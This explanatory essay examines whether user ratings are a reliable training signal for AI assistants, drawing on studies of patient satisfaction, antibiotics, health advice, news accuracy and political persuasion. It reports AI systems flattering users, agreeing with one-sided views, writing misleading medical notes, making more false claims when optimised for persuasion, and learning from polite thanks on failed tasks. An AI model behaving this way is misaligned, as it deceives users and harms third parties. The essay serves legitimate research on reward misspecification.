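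Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform changes only how compulsive its content is, the setting that maximises the length of a visit leaves the user with no benefit. The platform could reach the same length, 7.5 items, by holding the user's interest for longer, with $p = 0$ and $q$ at about 0.87, and the user would then gain 3.75. The platform therefore can't tell from the length of a visit whether the user benefited.

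This model is about engagement. Giving a thumbs-up is more deliberate than scrolling, but people still do it based on how they feel at the time. If an assistant writes a student's essay the night before a deadline, she may be sincerely grateful, but wish at exam time that she had written it herself. The model also assumes that the reflective self is always right, which is debatable, since people can be too harsh about their own pleasures.

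Some choices may not express a settled preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people choose between two pieces of unfamiliar text, then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants didn't notice 91% of the swaps. They may have cared little which text was better, but paid annotators also often have no stake in the text they judge.

### The costs fall on other people

Naveed and Fain also gave each version of their assistant the same 1,591 personal conflicts, each described once from each side. The most agreeable version told both parties they were not at fault in 62.7% of the conflicts, compared with 24.6% for the baseline and 19.4% for the accurate version. Sometimes neither party is at fault, so not all of these answers are mistakes, but that can't explain the difference between versions, since they all got the same conflicts. Both people might well give a thumbs-up,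 and neither rating would reflect what the advice did to the other person. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people more convinced they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship.

A rating can be a bad training target even when it tracks the rater's interest perfectly. A landlord who wants to keep a deposit he owes may get a skilful, misleading letter from an assistant, understand exactly what it achieves and never regret it. Asking him to rate the letter again a year later won't help, because the tenant bears the loss.

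### Who leaves a rating

Raters are also a small, self-selected group, as the rarity of hearts on Meta AI shows. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, notes that less satisfied users are more likely to have stopped using a product, so their opinions are missing from its ratings.

Suppose an answer pleases half of the people who read it, and that 10% of the pleased readers leave a rating but only 2% of the others do. About 83% of the ratings will then be positive. If every answer had the same bias, a developer could still use the ratings to tell which answers were better. That comparison becomes unreliable when the bias varies between answers. For example, a confident legal answer might please hundreds of laypeople and annoy the two solicitors who spot the error, and the only informed ratings would barely affect a simple count.

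### How much of the benefit must the user see?

A simple formula shows how these conditions can favour the wrong answer. Suppose that

$$\text{rating} = a \times \text{benefit} + (1-a) \times \text{pleasantness}$$

where $a$, between 0 and 1, is how much of the benefit the user can see. A correction has a benefit of 8 and a pleasantness of 3, while a flattering answer has 4 and 8. The correction's rating is $3 + 5a$ and the flattering answer's is $8 - 4a$, so the correction wins only if $a$ is greater than 5/9, or about 0.56. At $a = 0.4$, the user gives the correction 5.0 and the flattery 6.4. At $a = 0.7$, the scores are 6.5 and 5.2.

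Answers that the user can't check and results that come late both lower $a$. A threat to the user's self-image makes the correction less pleasant. If its pleasantness drops from 3 to 1, the user must see 64% of the benefit before the correction gets the higher rating. Users who rate by what they want in the moment give pleasantness more weight than they would on reflection. The formula leaves out harm to other people, as ratings usually do.

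### What optimisation does to a weak link

Now suppose a developer generates $N$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the best rating. Put ratings and user interest on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. An answer with rating $z$ then has an expected interest of $rz$, so choosing the best-rated answer changes the user's expected interest by

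$$r \times \mathbb{E}[\text{highest of } N \text{ standard normal draws}]$$

For $N = 16$, the expected highest draw is about 1.77. If $r = 0.5$, the user's interest rises by 0.88 standard deviations, which makes the chosen answer better than about 81% of all answers. If $r = -0.2$, interest falls by 0.35, and the chosen answer is worse than about 64% of them. The average rating rises by 1.77 either way, so a developer who watches only the ratings can't tell the two cases apart. Choosing from 100 answers instead of 16 increases the gain to 1.25 and the loss to 0.50.

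Both values of $r$ can come from the rating formula above. If benefit and pleasantness have equal spread and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, then

$$r = \frac{a + (1-a)\rho}{\sqrt{a^2 + (1-a)^2 + 2a(1-a)\rho}}$$

With $\rho = -0.5$, meaning that helpful answers tend to be less pleasant, $r$ is 0.5 when the user sees half of the benefit and about −0.2 when the user sees 24% of it. If benefit and pleasantness are unrelated, $r$ never falls below zero, so a user's ignorance alone only wastes the developer's effort. Training on ratings does harm when the user can see little of the benefit and helpful answers are usually less pleasant.

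A developer can't tell from ratings alone whether $r$ is positive, so someone has to measure the benefit separately. In *KnowSim*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) had people work through competition mathematics problems with an assistant, tested their knowledge before and after, and asked them to rate the interaction.

Real cases can be worse than this model predicts. In the model, stronger selection always helps if $r$ is positive, so overoptimisation can't occur. But a correlation measured on ordinary answers may not hold for the unusual answers that emerge in training, such as the misplaced goodbyes from Meta's assistant. Training also changes which answers the assistant produces, so a quirk selected in one round becomes more common in the next.

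A positive average can also hide harm. If $r$ is 0.6 for 90% of requests and −0.2 for the other 10%, the average is 0.52, but selecting on ratings makes the answers to that 10% worse. Those may be the requests where a bad answer does the most damage.

### Learning from polite customers

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a model learns from its users' reactions for weeks at a time. A small language model worked with simulated users by day, and each night Kongsilp trained it on the attempts that a separate model judged successful based on the users' reactions.

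In an online shop, the users knew whether the model had bought the right thing. One version of the judge counted polite farewells, such as "thanks for trying", as approval. Three of its five runs learned from these failures as if they were successes on the first night, and their scores fell to 3 or less out of 100. Another version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It counted only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 that the model reached when it learned from the true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the examples they learned from were still correct. Kongsilp doesn't know why, but clear verdicts were so rare that the model had only about two new examples a day.

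The improved judge did much worse in a customer service test, where customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had done its job. It interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. One customer who had asked to cancel all their flights thanked the agent warmly, although it hadn't completed the task. The larger of the two models tested went from completing 23% of the test tasks to completing 4%.

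Bad feedback doesn't explain all of that fall. The same model also fell from 23% to 13% when it learned from true outcomes, and with three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, which both groups had practised. The runs that learned from true outcomes finished at 35%, and those that learned from thanks finished at 2%.

Kongsilp advises trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. The models were small and real customers may be less polite, but the reasoning doesn't depend on model size or politeness. Reading customers' reactions better can help separate courtesy from approval, but it can't supply a fact the customer never had.

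The table restates the five conditions as tests for any domain and adds a sixth test about who does the rating. A "no" on any test is a reason to find out whether the helpful answer is usually the less pleasant one, and who is harmed if the rating is wrong.

| Condition | Test | Example of a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Can the user tell a good answer from a bad one? | Whether a clause in a lease is enforceable |
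| Timing | Does the user know the result, or can they predict it, when they rate? | Resealing a shower |
| Self-image | Can the user hear the honest answer without feeling judged? | Criticism of the user's political opinion |
| Considered wants | Would the user give the same rating after time to reflect? | A finished essay the night before a deadline |
| Other people | Does the rater bear most of the cost of a bad answer? | A misleading letter about a tenant's deposit |
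| Who rates | Do the people who rate resemble those who don't, including those who left? | Ratings from a product's remaining users |

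## Do people rate health care and health advice by whether it helps them?

Hospitals and insurers were collecting patients' ratings long before chatbots collected ratings from users. By 2018, patient experience made up a quarter of the score that Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, used to adjust its payments to hospitals, according to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* (Trinh, Fortier and Kain, 2019). Researchers have had years to study whether patients give higher ratings to care that helps them more. They still disagree about medical care as a whole, but the answer is clearer for some treatments.

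### Do satisfied patients fare better?

The best-known evidence that people don't rate health care by whether it helps them is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012). The researchers used five questions from a national American survey to score the satisfaction of 51,946 adults. Four asked how often doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time. The fifth asked people to rate their health care overall from 0 to 10. The researchers then compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for differences in age, income, insurance, health and past use of health care.

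Over the following year, the most satisfied patients cost 8.8% more to treat, their prescription drugs cost 9.1% more, and their odds of a hospital admission were 12% higher. The researchers also tracked deaths among 36,428 of the respondents over an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying (95% confidence interval, 5% to 53%).

Fenton and colleagues suspected overtreatment. Patients often ask for scans or drugs that will do them little good, doctors often agree, and patients like doctors who agree. Some of those treatments then cause harm. But the survey didn't record which treatments were unnecessary, so overtreatment is a guess about the cause. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider replied in *Satisfied to Death* (2012) that the result might have appeared for several methodological reasons.

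The link between satisfaction and death might arise because very ill people see more of their doctors, feel grateful to them and also die sooner. Fenton and colleagues partly answered this concern. The satisfied patients reported better health than the others, and their extra risk of death rose to 44% when the researchers excluded people with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases.

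*Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), by several of the same researchers, used a larger sample from the same survey. They followed 92,952 people and counted only deaths within two years. When they adjusted only for age, sex, income and similar facts, satisfaction had no link with death. When they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying than the least satisfied. This link held only for women, which nobody had predicted.

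Jerant and colleagues took this as evidence that hidden illness wasn't behind the original finding. It may instead point to a problem with the adjustment. People who rate their doctors highly may also rate their own health highly. If two women both call their health "good", but one gives generous ratings and the other is hard to please, the generous one is probably sicker. Comparing patients with the same self-rated health would then make satisfied patients appear more likely to die, even if satisfaction had no effect. The link remained when the researchers also adjusted for smoking, chronic diseases and use of health care, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

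Most other research suggests the opposite. Trinh and colleagues cite a review by Doyle and colleagues of 55 studies on patient experience, safety and clinical effectiveness, in which 77% of the results were positive associations, 22% showed no association and fewer than 1% were negative. Trinh and colleagues present these as shares of the studies, but one study out of 55 would be 1.8%, so the percentages probably count individual associations. That would give studies that reported many associations more influence on the total.

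Part of the benefit may come from what patients do after the appointment. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, found that people with better experiences of care were more likely to follow recommended treatment. If the treatment is sound, they will do better even if they couldn't tell it was sound, but the same trust would also lead them to follow bad advice.

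The newest of these comparisons, *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), matched patient surveys from 1,390 American hospitals with safety grades from Leapfrog, which rates hospitals from A to F. On a scale of 1 to 5, patients' average overall rating was 3.34 at hospitals with an A, 2.77 at those with a C and 1.57 at the seven with an F. When the researchers put all the survey topics into one model, better communication by nurses was still associated with an A grade, but better communication by doctors was associated with a lower chance of one. Kang and colleagues attribute the result for doctors to overlap between the survey questions rather than to any harm from good communication.

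None of these studies can show whether patients reward care that helps them. As Trinh and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically assign some patients to be satisfied and others dissatisfied. They can only observe who is satisfied, and satisfied patients differ from the rest in health, temperament and what they ask their doctors for. Hospital averages can also mislead, because a hospital with enough nurses may both answer call bells promptly and catch infections early. Ratings and safety would then rise together across hospitals even if patients noticed only the call bells.

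Training an assistant also depends on a narrower comparison between two possible answers to the same person. A hospital can have good ratings and keep its patients safe even if individual patients prefer the worse of two treatments. An experiment that randomly assigned some doctors to be paid by their ratings would be more useful to developers, because it would show what doctors do differently when they try to raise their scores.

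### Antibiotics for a cold

RAND's *The Great Patient Experience Survey Myth* (2014) argues that patients care more about how well a doctor communicates than about getting a particular treatment. Respiratory infections are a good test of this claim because doctors know that antibiotics are usually the wrong treatment. Most of these infections come from viruses, which antibiotics don't affect. An unnecessary course can cause severe diarrhoea and contributes to antibiotic resistance, which harms other people too.

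In 2018 Kathryn Martinez and colleagues analysed 8,437 online appointments for respiratory infections, a study described in WHYY's *Patients give doctors high marks for prescribing antibiotics for common sniffles*. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 66% of the appointments, about twice the appropriate rate according to a paediatrician outside the study. Getting an antibiotic was more strongly linked to patients' ratings than anything else the researchers measured.

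*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis at a company that trains its clinicians to avoid unnecessary antibiotics and to explain why. The study included only visits for bronchitis and upper respiratory infections, and excluded patients with another condition that might have justified antibiotics.

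| | Martinez's study | Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with an antibiotic | 66% | 14.8% |
| Five stars after no prescription | 72% | 92.4% |
| Five stars after another drug | 86% | 95.6% |
| Five stars after an antibiotic | 90% | 97.7% |

Patients in the second study rated their clinician immediately after the visit, before they could have taken the drug, so their ratings can't reflect whether it worked. Much of the effect didn't depend on the drug being an antibiotic, and patients seem to like leaving with a prescription of any kind. In Martinez's study, ratings were 18 percentage points higher for patients who were prescribed an antibiotic than for those who were prescribed nothing, and 14 points higher for those who were prescribed something else.

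Kambam and colleagues question whether the differences in their own data matter, given that more than nine in ten patients gave five stars whatever they received. For a patient choosing a doctor, they may not. The average works out at 4.97 stars with an antibiotic and 4.83 with no prescription. But a reward model learns from differences between answers, however high the average is. After adjustment for the type of visit, patient and clinician, the odds of five stars were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription. With the binary loss used for thumbs and hearts, the model's score is the log-odds of a good rating, so a reward model that reproduced this pattern would score the antibiotic higher by

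$$\ln 2.56 \approx 0.94$$

The worst ratings are even more lopsided. Visits without a prescription made up 23% of the total but received 265 of the 396 one-star ratings. A developer who used such ratings to train a model to avoid its worst answers would largely be training it to prescribe something.

The same pattern appears in children's care and in general practice. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) reports that across more than 12,000 online visits for children with respiratory illnesses, clinicians who prescribed antibiotics were more than three times as likely to get five stars. MDDUS's *Patient satisfaction ratings linked to antibiotic prescribing* (2015) reports that among 7,800 general practices in England, those that prescribed 25% fewer antibiotics had satisfaction scores 0.5% to 1% lower. Because practices' scores are so close together, a drop of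 that size would lower a practice's national ranking by three to six centile points.

*Help-seeking and antibiotic prescribing for acute cough*, a study of Chinese primary care, found that patients who got antibiotics were much more satisfied than those who didn't. They may have been more satisfied because the drugs helped them, as they recovered in 6.1 days on average, against 8.3 for the others. That difference could easily be chance, but the study was too imprecise to rule out a real benefit.

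Whether patients hope for antibiotics appears to affect their satisfaction more than whether they get them. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* followed people with coughs in several countries, 95% of whom were satisfied with their consultation. Going without antibiotics lowered satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for them.

RAND's argument is therefore partly right. The clinicians in Kambam's study prescribed antibiotics about half as often for bronchitis as clinicians at other online services, and about a quarter as often for upper respiratory infections, yet they kept excellent ratings. Their training in how to explain a refusal may have helped, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. An assistant trained on ratings could likewise learn to explain a refusal well, but it would score higher by giving people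 what they hoped for, which is also easier to learn.

Martinez's team suggested leaving visits for respiratory infections out of doctors' ratings. This would keep ratings for most of medicine and drop them where they reward a known mistake. A developer could do the same with an assistant's ratings if it knew where they rewarded mistakes.

### Can people tell when a chatbot's medical advice is wrong?

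Antibiotics are an unusually simple case because doctors largely agree on when to prescribe them. People bring assistants a much wider range of problems, often before they have seen a doctor.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) compared lay people's ratings of doctors' answers with their ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers from an AI model. Participants who didn't know the source found the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and satisfactory as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to act on them. The inaccurate answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference wasn't significant. The accurate AI answers scored higher than the doctors' on most measures. Since the inaccurate AI answers and the doctors' answers differed in who wrote them as well as in accuracy, the AI answers' style may have made up for their errors.

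Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that accuracy had the strongest influence on how much people trusted a chatbot's health advice. They showed 115 adults 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Five of the answers were wrong, and trust in those was about two points lower on a seven-point scale. A confident tone made little difference, and disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion.

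This is real evidence that lay ratings contain medical information. But between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the problem, judged the wrong advice to be accurate:

| Problem | Judged the wrong advice accurate | Judged it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 11% | 77% |
| Child with high fever | 17% | 71% |
| Rash | 22% | 58% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 42% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 36% | 42% |

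People did worst on chest pain and on headache with disturbed vision, either of which can be an emergency. But they did well on the feverish child, and one wrong answer per problem is too few to show that people are especially likely to miss dangerous errors.

The test was probably easier than judging health advice in real life. Participants saw three answers to each problem, so they could compare a wrong answer with right ones, which someone asking a chatbot at home can't do. Denecke and Gabarron had also asked an AI tool to write inaccurate answers on purpose, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than a model's ordinary mistakes. They labelled the answers themselves, without a clinician to check them. Still, the results are good evidence that ratings of health advice have some value. Training on them should discourage the errors that most people notice, leaving the ones that most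 people miss.

### Do people decide better with a chatbot?

A good answer helps only if it leads to a good decision. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to work through medical scenarios with one of three chatbots or with whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, and they were no better than people without a chatbot at naming a condition or choosing where to seek care.

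Newer models may do better, but one cause was that people often left out details the model needed, which has little to do with medical knowledge. A doctor would have asked for those details, but an assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings may learn not to ask, because of the bias against clarifying questions that Meta's chatbot team found.

Other failures come from a model's readiness to do as the user asks. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write notes based on a medical mistake. One request was for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol because Tylenol had new side effects, though they are the same drug. The models could match such names correctly when asked, but the three from OpenAI wrote the misleading notes every time. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts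 first, refusals rose to as much as 94%. The experiment can't show whether training on human approval made the models so compliant, but a user who believes the mistake will be pleased with the note.

### Which parts of a health answer can patients judge?

Patients know best whether they understood an explanation, whether the doctor treated them with respect and whether they had a chance to say what was worrying them. Satisfaction scores mostly measure these things. *Elements of patient satisfaction* (Goodrich and Lazenby, 2022) reviewed 30 papers and found that satisfaction was associated with courtesy, careful listening and good communication. One hospital safety study it cites found no relationship between satisfaction and complications or readmissions, although satisfaction was higher at hospitals where fewer patients died.

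AI assistants can do very well on the qualities that patients are best able to judge. Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026), in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, showed 224 people two answers to a question from a health forum, one by a physiotherapist and one by ChatGPT. On five-point scales, ChatGPT's answer scored 4.4 for empathy and the physiotherapist's 2.6, with a similar gap for clarity. The comparison was uneven, because ChatGPT wrote about 290 words with specific exercises and the physiotherapist wrote about 55. But there is no reason to think the raters were wrong about which answer was clearer. Three other physiotherapists also rated ChatGPT's answer as more accurate, so in this case training on the lay ratings would have done no harm.

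Patients are much worse at judging a diagnosis, since they usually consult someone because they don't know what is wrong. Urgency is even harder for them to judge, because reassurance is pleasant and usually turns out to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 200 people with a certain kind of headache needs hospital treatment that night. If an assistant tells all 200 to rest, 199 of them will have good reason to be pleased. A more careful assistant sends ten people to hospital, including the one who needs it, and the other nine wait for hours to learn that they are fine. If those nine are annoyed, the careful assistant pleases only 191 people. A simple count of ratings favours the assistant that missed the emergency, even if everyone rates the advice after they know the result.

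Patients also have difficulty judging unnecessary treatment in hindsight. A cold clears up by itself, so someone who took an antibiotic on Monday and felt well by the weekend may credit the drug. If asked for a second rating a week later, that patient would probably give five stars again.

A single thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user is rating an answer's medical accuracy or how clear and considerate it was. Asking users directly about accuracy might not solve this, because Trinh and colleagues report that surgical patients, who can't assess surgical technique, judge the quality of their care by how well the staff communicate. A developer could instead ask users only whether an answer was clear and considerate, and have clinicians judge its medical content, for example through physician-written rubrics such as OpenAI's HealthBench.

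## Do people rate news and civic information by whether it informs them?

People have less chance to learn which answers deserved their approval when they ask about news or civic matters than when they ask about their health. They may never find out that an account of a budget or a court ruling was wrong, because little in their own lives depends on it, whereas they often find out that advice about a rash was bad because the rash gets worse.

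Citizens vote, so one person's false belief can also harm other people. Those people have an interest in whether an answer is true, even if the reader is fully satisfied with it and remains so after years of reflection.

Most people still don't get news from AI assistants, but the number who do is growing. In the Reuters Institute's international survey, 10% of respondents said they use chatbots for news, up three percentage points in a year, as did 16% of those under 35 (Advanced Television, *Trust in news hits record low*, 2026). In Britain, one in five people use AI to get news, according to a survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026).

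### How accurate are assistants' answers about the news?

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages, grading accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answers separated opinion from fact.

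The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included crediting a news organisation with a false claim it hadn't made. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* also notes that 20% of answers had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%.

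Assistants had been improving on questions about BBC news, with the share of answers containing significant issues falling from 51% in February 2025 to 37% in the October study, according to ASIS International. The EBU hoped to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but it was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The companies have since replaced the models tested in 2025. More recent audits point to a subtler fault. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. If newer models make fewer plain errors, faults of this kind may make up a larger share of those that remain, and readers are less likely to notice them.

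The graders had a stake in the result, because assistants use broadcasters' work and compete with them for audiences. A misattributed quotation may also matter more to the broadcaster than to the reader. The audit didn't collect ratings from ordinary users, so it can't show whether they would have rated the faulty answers lower.

There is reason to doubt that people rate news and civic information by whether it informs them. BBC research released with the audit found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to produce accurate summaries (EBU, 2025). Readers could catch many sourcing errors by opening the link, but *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026). Missing context is even harder to catch. Suppose an assistant correctly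 tells a resident that the council has approved a new bypass, but leaves out that the money depends on a grant the government has already refused. Nothing in the answer would lead the resident to look for the grant.

### Can people tell when a political answer is wrong?

The most direct evidence comes from research on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold text conversations with AI models or with human persuaders, including champion debaters. Most conversations were about British policy issues. The researchers checked the factual claims and asked people to rate their conversation partner.

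The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate accounted for only 0.25% of the variation in people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

People did feel they had learned less when the AI wrote less. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to the message length and typing speed of human debaters, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, and so did their ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments. A developer who trained an assistant on users' ratings of how informative its answers were would probably get one that made more claims, with no pressure for those claims to be true.

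This result looks worse than the one for health advice, where Denecke and Gabarron's participants could compare several answers and trusted the wrong ones noticeably less. That is probably in part because most adults have had heartburn or a fever and know roughly what to do about it, while few know how many people claimed asylum last year.

People may even prefer the less accurate source. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model more informative and collaborative than people who heard the case against it, and came away with more trust in AI.

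An assistant trained on those ratings would learn to promote conspiracy theories, at least to people already wondering about them. But the conversations may have differed in more than accuracy, since a model that treats someone's suspicion as reasonable is probably more pleasant to talk to than one that explains it away. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting the theories. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but they would not learn from ratings alone that they need to.

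### Do people prefer chatbots that share their politics?

People's political opinions are often part of their self-image, so an assistant that challenges those opinions may lose approval. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*.

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate some participants' views on gun control, and to question others' views and open them up to alternatives. A third group used the chatbot without special instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

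People preferred the chatbots that agreed with them to the ones that disagreed, and chose to interact with the agreeing ones. Talking to an agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to a disagreeing one made them less so. People also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

When people have just stated an opinion, asking them whether an answer was fair may reward much the same answers as asking whether they enjoyed it, so a developer who distrusts enjoyment as a target may gain little by switching to fairness. These users had reason to call the disagreeing chatbot biased, since the researchers had told it to push against them, but they failed to notice that the agreeing chatbot was biased too.

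The third experiment separated an agreeing chatbot's validation from the one-sided facts it offers. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others validated or disagreed without giving facts. The one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while people's enjoyment came from the validation. In principle, an assistant could be warm about someone's opinion and still give them the facts on both sides. Training on enjoyment wouldn't prevent this, but it would do little to reward the assistant for including the other side.

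These chatbots were instructed to agree, so they were probably more one-sided than an ordinary assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives some reason to worry less about ordinary assistants. According to its abstract, as quoted by Human Progress, 1,500 people took AI advice on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The assistant flattered them and gave more reasons for what they were already inclined to do, but on average its advice still moved their choices away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not expected this.

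This may be because people start out knowing mostly their own side's reasons, so even in a lopsided list, more of what is new to them comes from the other side. The two studies also measured different things, choices in an economic task and opinions on abortion. Together they suggest that people do prefer agreement, and that the harm depends on how much a developer lets that preference shape the assistant.

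### What can ratings from both parties reveal?

The best evidence in favour of ratings comes from a study of political slant by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, described in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They showed 10,007 Americans anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 contested topics. Participants compared the answers head-to-head for slant, making 180,126 judgements.

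*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a weaker one in models from seven. If people simply called any answer they disliked biased, Democrats would have complained about right-wing answers. On average, people couldn't distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral, and they saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's.

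A little algebra shows why ratings from both sides are worth more than a larger number from one. Let $t$ be how far an answer leans left of the midpoint between the parties, and let $b$ be the distortion that comes from each rater's own politics. Republicans then see a slant of $t + b$ and Democrats see $t - b$. With ratings from Republicans alone, a developer can't tell a slanted answer from a neutral one that Republicans dislike. With both, the average of the two party scores is

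$$\frac{(t+b) + (t-b)}{2} = t$$

and the distortion cancels. If even Democrats see a left-wing slant, $t$ must be larger than $b$. A simple average over all users doesn't work as well. If 70% of the raters are Democrats, the average is $t - 0.4b$, so an answer that leans left by $0.4b$ appears neutral. The calculation also assumes that the two parties distort by the same amount, which they may not. Scoring by agreement across groups is the idea behind bridging algorithms, which some social media platforms already use.

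When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, users found the answers less biased and of higher quality. In a later round of the project, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality scores to answers that raters had judged unslanted. Partisans rated answers slanted towards their own side higher than their opponents did, but they rated neutral answers higher still.

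That last result could be partly circular, since people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. The neutrality instruction is better evidence, because the researchers used it to change the answers.

This result may differ from that of Rathje and colleagues, whose participants liked being agreed with, because the settings were different. Hall's raters compared written answers to general questions side by side, with slant as the explicit topic, and nobody had asked for their own opinions and then challenged them. People seem able to recognise a balanced answer when they are evaluating it for slant, but find it harder when their own opinions are under discussion. If so, a developer would learn more about political fairness from a panel of Democrats and Republicans than from thumbs-up ratings in users' own conversations.

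Such a panel would supply Americans' own judgments of political slant, which Hall reports often differ from those of language models. He also says the panel can't establish accuracy, since people may see an accurate answer as slanted and a false one as neutral. The $t$ in the formula measures distance from the midpoint of public opinion, not from the truth, so if both parties share a mistake, their ratings will agree on it.

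### Does making a chatbot more persuasive make it less accurate?

Developers can measure and train on changes in a user's opinion, just as they can with a thumbs-up. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is the same procedure as choosing replies by predicted approval, except that the reward model predicts opinion change.

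The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on the most persuasive conversations and compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's own post-training. They then checked how many of the chatbots' claims were accurate. All figures below are changes in percentage points.

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
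| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Changes to training and instructions both made chatbots more persuasive but less accurate. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed in GPT-4o's training, so nobody outside the company can say which training change was responsible. Telling chatbots to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but only 62% of the March GPT-4o's claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.

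The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The number of claims persuaded people, and a model that produces many claims quickly gets a larger share of them wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. People in those conditions therefore received roughly seven times as many false claims and about three times as many true ones.

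This is a fairly innocent way for accuracy to decline, and a developer may be able to avoid it. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less so. Listeners couldn't tell the difference, so developers need something other than listeners' reactions to keep models accurate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. That distinction is harder to rely on when people hear 37 claims in 15 minutes and can't inspect most of them.

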